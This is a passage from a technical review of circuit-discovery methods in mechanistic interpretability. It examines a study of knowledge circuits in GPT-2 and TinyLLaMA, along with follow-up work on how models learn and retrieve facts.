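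where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the two prompts. They used $m = 5$ steps. In the example with $f$, five steps would sample the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, giving an average of 0.4 and an estimate of $-0.8$. More steps would bring it closer to $-1$.

EAP-IG saves time by blending the embeddings of the two prompts, so the same five passes score every edge. But integrated gradients are exact only if the path varies the quantity that the intervention changes, which here is the signal on the edge, so the scores are still approximate. Hanna and colleagues found that its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, although EAP-IG was better at identifying the few most important edges.

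That made a large difference to the circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including a factual one with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". On the factual task, EAP-IG circuits preserved at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance than EAP circuits at every size tested. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits preserved none of it until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. EAP-IG did worse than real patching on a task where John gives something to Mary and the model has to predict "Mary". When scored by the difference between the two names' logits, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60%, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

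Gradient methods may be especially inaccurate on factual prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching for heads and MLPs in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects when the task was to predict the right name, but 42–69% on factual prompts. Part of this gap may come from how the prompts were altered, since the first task swapped names and the second inserted a random token. But a task about years, which also used random tokens, had errors of 7–44%.

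Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinear behaviour in the layers after the component. They corrected for it by adding a second-order term:

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's signal, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error on the name task from 20% to under 4%. On factual prompts it only fell from 53% to 49%. For a fact, then, a high score from a gradient method is a good reason to test an edge directly, but it is weak evidence of how much the edge matters.

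### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC tests edges one at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Both can miss edges that matter only in combination. Bhaskar and colleagues addressed this by training all the choices together. In their method, Edge Pruning, the input to component $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} \left( m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the altered prompt. The mask $m_{ji}$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal signal, and at 0 it carries the replacement. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes more of them towards zero. At the end, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1.

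"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared circuits that each left out about 96.6% of the edges, using 200 varied examples of the name task. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes. The paper also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit of 1,041 edges from that model answered 79% of a set of Boolean logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

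Because the training directly rewards a close match, it might find a subgraph that reproduces the full model's output but computes it differently. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence for this concern when they ran an older mask-learning method on control networks whose weights they had reset. The method could still find subgraphs that scored fairly well. They concluded that such methods were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

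### Graphs built from features

These methods usually treat whole heads and MLPs as nodes. An MLP has thousands of neurons and contributes to many unrelated tasks, so knowing it is in a circuit doesn't explain much. Single neurons often contribute to unrelated tasks too. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but a feature before an MLP affects one after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, and the strength of that connection varies with the input.

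A *transcoder* gets around this by imitating the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a wide network with one hidden layer:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They trained it to minimise

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a(x)\|_1$$

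The first term makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's. The second penalises activity, so only a few of the features in $a(x)$ are active on any input. If feature $i$ writes the vector $d_i$ to the residual stream and a feature $j$ in a later layer reads along the vector $e_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same position is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only the activation $a_i$ changes from prompt to prompt.

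*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out prompts where the original was very confident, but the match is still too weak for the replacement to substitute for the original.

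They therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. At each position and layer, it adds the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction as an error term. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear.

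The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each edge is one node's contribution to another, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. Their graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport contains one path from the name to "basketball" and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, much like the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described.

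The exact match is weak evidence that the graph explains the model, because the error terms guarantee it. These terms have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain how the model computed whatever they contain. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show which information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about capitals with one-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged this chain into features in the first layer.

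For these reasons, they treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and test it by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The local replacement model as a whole matched the original less well, and the effects of a change in the two models diverged over successive layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs on open models.

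| Method | Nodes | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Heads and MLPs | One run per edge | Suppressing edges and backup routes |
| EAP | Heads and MLPs | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Edges where the gradient is near zero |
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | About five times as much as EAP | Edges that matter only in combination |
| Learned masks | Heads and MLPs | A training run and extra GPU memory | Other circuits that match the output equally well |
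| Attribution graphs | Features, tokens and error terms | Training the transcoders in advance | Why heads attend where they do, and anything in the error terms |

EAP-IG is a common choice in current work. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default among 13 methods. They point out that needing paired prompts is a practical obstacle for many datasets. Their toolkit includes two methods that work without pairs, one of which learns masks.

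### Faithfulness and necessity

Once a search has produced a circuit $C$, researchers test it by controlling which edges carry their normal signals. In a circuit-only run, the edges in $C$ carry the signals from the normal, or clean, prompt, and all other edges carry signals from the corrupted one. A circuit-ablated run does the reverse. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, define *faithfulness* $F$ and *necessity* $N$ as

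$$F = \frac{m_{\text{only}} - m_{\text{corr}}}{D}, \qquad N = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{abl}}}{D}, \qquad D = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}$$

where $m$ is the chosen measure of the behaviour, taken in the circuit-only, corrupted, clean or circuit-ablated run, and $D$ is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For the France prompt, $m$ could be the logit for "French" minus the logit for "Italian". Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, $-2$ on the corrupted prompt about Italy, and 3.1 when only the circuit carries clean signals. Then

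$$F = \frac{3.1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{5.1}{6} = 0.85$$

If ablating the circuit brings $m$ down to $-1.4$, then $N = 5.4/6 = 0.90$.

The two scores can differ widely. If a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing one of them could have a faithfulness near 1 and a necessity near 0. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP may show the opposite pattern, since breaking it can ruin the answer while keeping only that edge restores nothing. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out components that suppress "French", $m$ might rise to 4.6, giving $F = 1.1$. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report such values without adjusting them. They mean that the circuit behaves differently from the model, even though it scores higher on the task.

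Many studies call a circuit faithful if $F$ is at least 0.85. Hanna and colleagues set this as a target for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges, and others adopted it, but it is a convention with no special theoretical meaning. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used it in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* to study how four models decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and enlarged each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%. This required 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B but 7–13% in the other three models, so circuits with the same faithfulness can differ greatly in how localised they are. They also tested necessity separately, and found that random sets of edges of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful.

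A faithful circuit can still omit parts of the mechanism, such as a promoting head and a suppressing head whose effects cancel out. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit *complete* if it has no such gaps, and they know of no efficient test for this. Yao and colleagues instead use *completeness* to mean a circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour by itself. They measure it with Hit@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the ten most likely tokens. Their scores are not directly comparable with $F$, because an answer that falls from first place to tenth still counts as a success.

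## What did the knowledge-circuits study find in GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA?

Yao and colleagues searched GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large for circuits that supply an answer from the model's weights. Earlier circuit studies mostly used tasks where the answer already appears in the prompt, such as repeating a name. They also ran preliminary experiments on TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They mainly found that circuits of a few hundred edges can often recall facts without the rest of the model. They also describe what individual heads do, and use circuits to study wrong answers, prompts with examples, two-step questions and edits to a model's facts.

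### The facts and the search

The facts come from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled for their work on linear maps. It has 47 relations, each with a list of subjects and objects and a template for turning a subject into a prompt. Of these, 26 are factual (9,696 examples); 8 are commonsense, such as the colour of a fruit's inside (374); 6 are linguistic, such as antonyms (806); and 7 are about biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation (213). Hernandez and colleagues took the factual relations from Wikidata and an existing collection of facts, and wrote the others themselves. One relation lists the mothers of 994 people, while those for capital cities and official languages cover only 24 countries each.

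To explain recall, the researchers built circuits from facts that the model could already recall, meaning that the right answer was among its ten most likely tokens (Hit@10). GPT-2 medium met this standard for 4,721 of the 9,696 factual examples.

That test is lenient for some relations. GPT-2 medium got 510 of 513 musicians' instruments right, but a model could do well by listing the same ten common instruments after any musician's name. When Hernandez and colleagues accepted just the model's top prediction, the much larger GPT-2 XL got only about 144 right, even with eight worked examples in the prompt.

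For other relations the test may be too strict, because Yao and colleagues gave the model no worked examples. GPT-2 medium produced the right past tense for 1 of 76 verbs, while GPT-2 XL, given examples, got about 54. The smaller model probably encodes more than one past tense but failed because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected.

For each relation, the researchers used one set of facts to build a circuit and another set of equal size to test it. They searched with ACDC and zero ablation, which has weaknesses. They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 to find a suitable circuit size for each type of knowledge. The example command in Yao and colleagues' code builds a circuit for capital cities with 20 examples and a threshold of 0.01. A search for one relation in GPT-2 medium took one to two days. The team later updated the code to include EAP-IG, which takes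 three to four minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters.

Circuit sizes are hard to compare because the threshold could vary. The circuit for people's native languages has 92 edges and the one for capital cities has 451, but this doesn't show that recalling capital cities uses five times as much of the model.

### How well the circuits recall facts

The table gives Hit@10 scores for GPT-2 medium, the only model for which the paper reports such scores. The last column, calculated from counts in the paper's appendix, is the share of each relation's examples that the full model got right.

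| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts | Full model, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms of adjectives | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| First letter of a word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Last letter of a word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Category of an object | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
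| Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Religion associated with a name | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Age associated with an occupation | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
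| Gender associated with an occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Birthplace associated with a name | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that less than 10% of the model's graph can maintain over 70% of its performance. Even the largest circuit, with 573 edges, is well below 10%, at under 1% of the roughly 81,000 connections between components. The 70% figure is based on the average of 0.73 on the facts used to build the circuits. The researchers had chosen these facts because the model got them right, and ACDC then kept the edges that mattered most for those answers. On the test facts, the circuits averaged 0.47 and the full model 0.44.

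Results for individual circuits varied widely around the averages. The circuit for the colours inside fruit recalled only 20% of the facts used to build it, although the full model recalled them all. ACDC may have removed many edges whose individual effects were small but whose combined effect was large. The circuit for capital cities recalled every fact used to build it but none of the test facts. The full model also recalled none of the test facts, so we can't tell from this result whether the circuit works for other countries.

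Some of the test sets must also have been very small. If the researchers divided 24 countries equally between building the circuit and testing it, they had at most 12 for the test. The scores for official languages, 0.16 and 0.75, match two and nine correct answers out of 12, so a few different answers could change the result substantially.

A circuit and the full model can get equal scores while recalling different facts. Both scored 0.42 on the religions associated with names, but they could have been right about different names. Comparing their answers one fact at a time would better test whether the circuit does what the model does.

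The paper uses *completeness* to mean what is usually called faithfulness. Its definition echoes Conmy and colleagues' question of whether a search method identifies the subgraph corresponding to the algorithm the network implements. A high Hit@10 score is weak evidence that it does, because a different computation could also put the right answer among the top ten tokens.

The conference version of the paper adds a comparison with random circuits of the same size, which scored 0.00 on all 14 test sets. This shows that not just any few hundred connected edges would work. But the baseline is weak, because deleting over 99% of a network's edges at random will almost certainly stop it from producing sensible text. The random circuits failed even at naming the gender associated with an occupation, a task with very few plausible answers.

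A stricter comparison would use a circuit built for a different relation, such as testing whether the circuit for capital cities can also recall official languages. If it could, much of that circuit would probably be general machinery for completing sentences about countries. If it couldn't, that would be stronger evidence that the circuits are specific to what they recall.

### Do the circuits remove noise?

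On five of the 14 test sets, the circuit did better than the full model. The biggest improvement was on official languages, from 0.16 to 0.75. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that noise from other components lowers the full model's performance.

The overall improvement depends heavily on that one relation, and removing most of the model doesn't help in general. Without that relation, the circuits average 0.45 on the test facts, compared with 0.46 for the full model. The circuits did worse than the model on four relations, including the colours inside fruit, where the score fell from 0.93 to 0.13.

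The full model's test scores also conflict with the appendix. According to the appendix, GPT-2 medium ranks the right answer in its top ten for all 24 official languages, so it should score 1.00 on any selection of them, but its reported test score is 0.16. It also does this for all 24 capital cities in the appendix but for none in the test. If the researchers built the circuits from facts the model got right, the facts left for testing might be harder on average, but that can't explain the gap for relations where the model got every fact right. They may have worded the prompts differently in the two experiments, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

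The apparent improvements depend on the full model's low test scores. In four of the five cases, the circuit's test score is below the share of the whole dataset that the full model got right. For official languages, the circuit scored 0.75, while the model scored 0.16 on the test and 1.00 on the whole dataset. Native languages are the exception, where the circuit scored 0.76 and the model scored 0.50 on the test and 0.34 on the whole dataset.

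Even if some of the improvements are real, the removed components may not be noise. The search always drops edges that suppress the right answer, but such an edge might be useful on other prompts, or might keep the model from being overconfident on the prompt being tested.

A circuit can also improve its Hit@10 score without distinguishing the facts any better. Suppose GPT-2 tends to continue "The official language of Chile is" with words like "the" and "a", and ranks "Spanish" fifteenth. Removing edges that raise the scores of those words might move ten common languages, including Spanish, into the top ten. The circuit would score a hit, but it might give the same ten languages for Norway. To rule this out, the researchers would need to check whether the circuit ranks Spanish above other languages for Chile but not for Norway.

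### Inside the France circuit

The circuits in the table each cover a whole relation. To see how components work together, the researchers also built one for a single fact, using the prompt "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 medium. From the tokens that each head attends to and those that it promotes, they describe three types of head:

- A *mover head* attends from the last token to the subject and transfers information about it.
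- A *relation head* attends to the words that express the relation and promotes tokens related to them.
- A *mixture head* attends to both the subject and the relation. In these experiments, such heads usually behaved like mover heads.

These categories resemble the subject, relation and mixed heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe, but Yao and colleagues set no numerical boundary between their categories.

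In the paper's notation, L14H7 is head 7 in layer 14, and MLP17 is the MLP in layer 17. The earliest highlighted component is L7H14, a relation head whose output promotes the names of languages, such as "Arabic". It has a strong effect on L14H7, a mover head that attends to "France". L14H13, a relation head in the same layer as L14H7, promotes the words "language" and "Language".

The heads L14H7, L14H13 and L15H0 all feed into MLP17. According to the logit lens, "French" becomes the top token at the end of the prompt just after MLP17. Its probability keeps rising in later layers, with help from the relation head L18H14 and the mover head L20H6.

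Yao and colleagues favour the explanation, proposed by Geva and colleagues, that L14H7 extracts the answer from the subject's position, where earlier layers have already added it. They favour it because L14H7's output already contains "French", and the circuit has a direct edge from this head to the final output. Some earlier researchers proposed instead that mover heads bring the subject itself, here "France", to the last position, where an MLP converts it into the answer. But Yao and colleagues found that the probability of "France" at the last position is close to zero in every layer.

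The direct edge is fairly good evidence that the head itself supplies part of the answer. The low probability of "France" is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, the logit lens can mislead before the final layers. L14H7 could also both supply "French" and pass on information about France that MLP17 then uses.

The knowledge-circuits study found that the rank of "French" improves gradually through the early and middle layers before MLP17 brings it to the top, whereas Geva and colleagues found a distinct extraction step in the later layers.

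To test what the heads do, the researchers removed a mover head from the circuit and found that "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely. Removing a relation head instead made words like "a" and "that" more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, any fall in "French" must make other words more likely, and those words indicate what the remaining components promote. The circuit still promotes languages without the mover head but is less able to pick the right one, whereas removing the relation head makes it less likely to output a language at all. This fits the additive account from Chughtai and colleagues, although the evidence comes from one prompt.

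Other parts of the description have less support:

| Component | Proposed role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| L7H14 | Tells L14H7 which property to extract | A conjecture, based on the edge between the two heads and the tokens L7H14 promotes |
| L14H7 | Extracts "French" from the position of "France" | Attention, logit lens and direct edge to the output; removing a mover head favours other languages |
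| L14H13 | Supplies the relation | Attention and logit lens; removing a relation head favours words that are not languages |
| MLP17 | Combines the information and puts "French" first | Logit lens before and after the layer, and the edges leading into it |
| L18H14 and L20H6 | Strengthen the answer together | Attention, logit lens and position in the circuit, with no separate test of cooperation |

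ACDC's ablations show that the answer depends on the edge from L7H14 to L14H7, but they don't show what information passes along it. Yao and colleagues say their idea that L7H14 acts as a signal needs further investigation. One test would be to replace L7H14's output with its output on a prompt about France's currency. If the idea is right, L14H7 should then extract information about currency instead of language.

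According to slides from a talk about the paper by Yao and colleagues, some components of the circuits still lack an interpretation. The edges also don't show where the fact is stored. L14H7 could store the association between France and French in its own weights, or copy "French" from the subject's position after an earlier MLP has retrieved it.

### Components that recur across relations

Some heads appear in the circuits of several relations. In GPT-2 medium, L21H12 is in the circuits for the country a city is in, the birthplace associated with a name, and the language of a country. Yao and colleagues describe it as storing and mapping information about countries. L7H14, from the France example, is also in the circuit for official currencies. Yao and colleagues suggest that such heads specialise in a topic rather than a particular task.

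TinyLLaMA also reuses some components across facts. Head L15H11 is important both for the countries of landmarks and for the countries associated with people's names. MLP18 appears in the lists for landmarks and for the colours inside fruit, so at least some of the shared components aren't specific to countries. A head that contributes to many facts might store associations for all of them, or it might do a more general job, such as copying whatever is at the subject's position. We can't tell which from its presence in several circuits.

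The two model families differ in how gradually the answer emerges. In both GPT-2 models, the average rank of the right answer improves over many layers, and heads and MLPs in several layers contribute. TinyLLaMA has fewer specialised heads in its later layers, and the rank improves sharply around a few layers. The researchers think this difference may be related to the models' capacity for storing knowledge, but they didn't test that. TinyLLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in its training data and its form of attention, so many explanations are possible.

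On average across relations, the circuits in GPT-2 medium include a larger share of the lower layers' components than of the upper layers'. The paper interprets this as the model processing the prompt and extracting general information. The graph's structure may explain part of the pattern, because early heads have more outgoing edges and so more chances for at least one to be kept by the search. A head in layer 0 connects to 393 later nodes, while a head in the last layer connects to two.

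### Wrong answers and prompts with examples

If circuits explain how a model recalls facts, they should also help explain its factual errors. The paper's main example is the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", which the model continues with "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". The logit lens shows that both words rise in the model's predictions until about layer 15. The mover head L15H10 then promotes "Malaysian". "Ringgit" recovers somewhat in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to overtake "Malaysian".

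Yao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate, or state falsehoods, when a circuit has no effective mover head or when its mover head selects the wrong information. They suggest that circuits for the right and wrong answers may compete. This is plausible, but in the Malaysia case the only evidence is that the two words change rank. One could test the idea by replacing L15H10's output and checking whether the model then answers "Ringgit".

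The example is also questionable as a case of hallucination, because the currency's full name is the Malaysian ringgit and "Malaysian" could be the first word of a correct answer. In that case, the head may have only affected which form of the name the model produced, without causing a factual error. A prompt where the model names another country's currency would be a clearer example.

The researchers also tested more directly how examples in the prompt help. They added a worked example, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller", to questions the model had gotten wrong, and this led it to the right answer. The circuit for the prompt with the example contained several attention heads that weren't in the original circuit. These heads attended mainly to the example and behaved like induction heads.

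Yao and colleagues then ablated the new heads and compared the effect with ablating random heads. The table gives the model's scores on five relations:

| Relation | No ablation | New heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative adjectives | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Sentiment of a word | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Phase of a substance | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
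| Occupation of a person | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

Ablating the new heads lowered the scores by 12 to 34 points, while ablating random heads lowered them by less than 8. This is good evidence that the model relies on the new heads when it has an example to follow. Random heads are a somewhat weak control, though, because the search selected the new heads for their effect on the answer, and most heads have little effect on any given prompt. A stricter control would use heads that were already important without the example.

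It is less clear what the heads contribute. In the preprint, the researchers suggest that the heads help to "reactivate" the model's knowledge. They might instead only indicate what kind of answer is needed. GPT-2 medium got only 7 of 68 comparative adjectives right without an example, and it may well have stored more of them without detecting that the prompt called for one. In that case, the new heads would be necessary for the right answer but would not store any of the facts, much like the induction heads they resemble.

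### Two-step and reversed questions

The paper also compares the circuits of related questions. One set concerns questions that combine two facts, such as "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is". To answer this step by step, a model would first recall that Mugler, a fashion designer, is from France, and then recall France's currency. The researchers chose cases where the model could answer both the combined question and the separate ones. They measured the overlap as

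$$\mathrm{Hit}_{\text{node}} = \frac{|N_{\text{multiple}} \cap N_{\text{single}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

where $N_{\text{single}}$ is the set of components in the circuit for one of the simpler questions and $N_{\text{multiple}}$ is the set for the combined question. The combined circuit contained 83% of the components for the first step and 70% of those for the second. It also contained 71% of the components for a single question that merges the two relations, in the way that "mother tongue" merges "home country" and "language".

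These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. GPT-2 medium has only 410 nodes, and a circuit with hundreds of edges may include a large share of them. If the combined circuit contained 60% of the nodes, a random set of nodes would overlap with it by about 60%. The measure also favours large circuits, because adding nodes to the combined circuit can only increase the overlap.

The overlap in edges is more informative. The combined circuit contained 63% of the edges for the first step, 45% of those for the second and 49% of those for the merged question. By chance, two sets of a few hundred edges would share less than 1%. But circuits for unrelated questions might also share many edges, especially in the early layers that process almost any prompt. Yao and colleagues don't report the overlap for unrelated questions.

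A change to the prompts casts doubt on whether the models work through the two steps. When the researchers deleted the words for the first step, leaving something like "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is", GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still give the answer to the full question, even though people don't have official currencies. The models may be combining what they associate with Mugler, including France, with the request for a currency. If so, the shared components needn't carry out a chain of reasoning. The effect was much weaker in an aligned model, though the paper leaves the reason open.

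The last comparison is between a relation and its reverse, which language models often fail to recall (the "reversal curse"). The researchers used only superhero–person facts that the model could recall in both directions. The circuits for the two directions shared about 70% of their components and used the same mover heads. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may store the related information in the same place.

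As with the two-step questions, it is unclear how much two unrelated circuits would overlap. The model could also store the two directions separately and still use the same mover heads for both, because a head can carry whatever information the earlier layers have put at the subject's position. The study included only facts that worked in both directions, so the result can't explain why reversal so often fails. A more informative experiment would change the weights that support recall in one direction and check whether recall in the other direction changes too.

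## Do the findings hold in larger models and as models learn?

Yao and colleagues built their circuits in models of at most 1.1 billion parameters, and only after training finished. Later researchers have tracked circuits while a model learns new facts, and have looked for them in models several times larger. They often find similar kinds of specialised components, but some of their circuits are much larger than Yao's. Model families also differ in where recall is concentrated.

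### How circuits change as a model learns new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued training GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLLaMA and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies. The largest of these small models, Phi-1.5, has 1.3 billion parameters. Each biography gave a person's birth date, city, university, major and employer. Some facts were about subjects the model already knew something about, and others were completely new. Each person appeared in the training text between one and 27 times.

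The researchers built circuits with EAP-IG at intervals during training and measured their Hit@10 on held-out facts. Circuits for facts about familiar subjects scored higher throughout, as did circuits for people who appeared more often. The full model also learned facts about familiar subjects more easily, so this finding applies to learning in general, not only to circuits.

To see how the circuits' structure changed, they measured how evenly importance is spread over the edges:

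$$H(C) = -\sum_{e \in C} P(e) \log P(e)$$

$P(e)$ is edge $e$'s share of the circuit's total EAP-IG score. For a circuit with four edges, this entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if the edges have equal shares, and about 0.17 if one edge has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

The entropy fell quickly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the other two models, and then more slowly. An epoch is one pass through the training text. Ou and colleagues call the periods before and after this change *formation* and *optimisation*. During formation in the GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads rose from almost zero and the share of relation heads fell, mainly in the middle and later layers. Both shares then levelled off, while recall kept improving.

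An experiment on GPT-2 small suggests that the new structure matters. The researchers took the edges selected at each checkpoint and tested them at every other checkpoint. Edges selected after the turning point performed 54% better, on average, than edges selected before it.

They also conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow, with the middle and later layers first learning to extract a property and the lower layers then enriching the subject's representation. The evidence about the lower layers is indirect. Recall improved while the circuits' structure stayed roughly the same, but this could also happen if the later heads became better at extraction. Moving lower-layer weights from a late checkpoint into an earlier one would be a more direct test.

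These circuits are also much larger than the original ones. To keep over 70% of the full model's performance, Ou and colleagues retained 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 20,000 in GPT-2 medium and 50,000 in each of the other models. That is about 25% of the edges in GPT-2 small and 9% in GPT-2 medium, even counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The circuits Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-2 medium had at most 573 edges, under 1% of a coarser graph. The two studies used different search methods and facts, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but a few hundred edges may not be enough in general.

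A model can also store a fact without being able to retrieve it from every kind of prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers trained Pythia-410M on facts about countries written as ordinary statements, then asked for the same facts in list form. The model never generated the right answer, even for facts it could recall from a statement. When they copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on the statement form into the run on the list, accuracy rose to about 95%.

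Inserting the state from a statement about a different fact worked almost as well. At layer 4, for example, the model was right 95.1% of the time with the other fact's state and 96.3% with the same fact's. The inserted state therefore can't have supplied the answer. It probably cued the model to retrieve the answer using the country named in the list. Replacing only the last token of the list prompt was enough to bring recall to about 95%. Something similar might explain why GPT-2 medium could answer questions once Yao and colleagues added a worked example.

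### When a common association crowds out a rarer one

Yao and colleagues suggested that models state falsehoods when a head selects the wrong information, but their Malaysia example was weak evidence. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied one kind of error, *knowledge overshadowing*, in more controlled conditions. It occurs when a common association overrides a rarer one. For example, if five of a studio's films are comedies and the sixth is a drama, a model might learn to associate the studio with comedies and call the drama a comedy too.

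They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens arranged in this pattern. Each prompt had four background tokens, like the name of the studio, and one distinguishing token, like the title of the film. There were 5, 25 or 100 prompts with the common answer for each one with the rare answer. The measure of overshadowing was

$$\frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

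This ratio often approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began making the error sooner but also recovered sooner. With a larger dataset, models began making the error sooner and recovered more slowly. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each kind of prompt contributes to the training loss. At first, common prompts account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the answers to those. Once the model has learned them, rare prompts account for more of the remaining loss.

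As the model recovered, heads appeared in its circuits that gave more than 20% of their attention to the distinguishing token, which is more than an equal share in a five-token prompt. In one 400-edge circuit, such a head in layer 5 fed into the MLP of the same layer, where the rare answer overtook the common one. This fits the idea that the error comes from attending too little to what makes the prompt different, but it is a correlation across checkpoints. Ablating these heads in a recovered model and checking whether the error returns would test whether they cause the recovery.

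Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the error by removing edges. They fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on invented facts and found prompts for which it still gave the common answer. They then searched for the number of edges that most favoured the rare answer, and the resulting circuit gave that answer in the example they show. This is weak support for the claim by Yao and colleagues that a circuit can outperform the full model because it leaves out noise, since the search selected circuits for giving the desired answer. A circuit with fewer edges might also start giving the rare answer to the common prompts. Huang and colleagues say the method still needs a comprehensive evaluation.

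### Heads for time and for relations

Some facts, such as who is president of South Korea, depend on the date. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, used EAP-IG to build circuits for such facts in three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini. The prompts named a year and asked about presidents, company heads, defence or footballers' teams. For comparison, the researchers built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the colour inside a fruit or the value of a Roman numeral.

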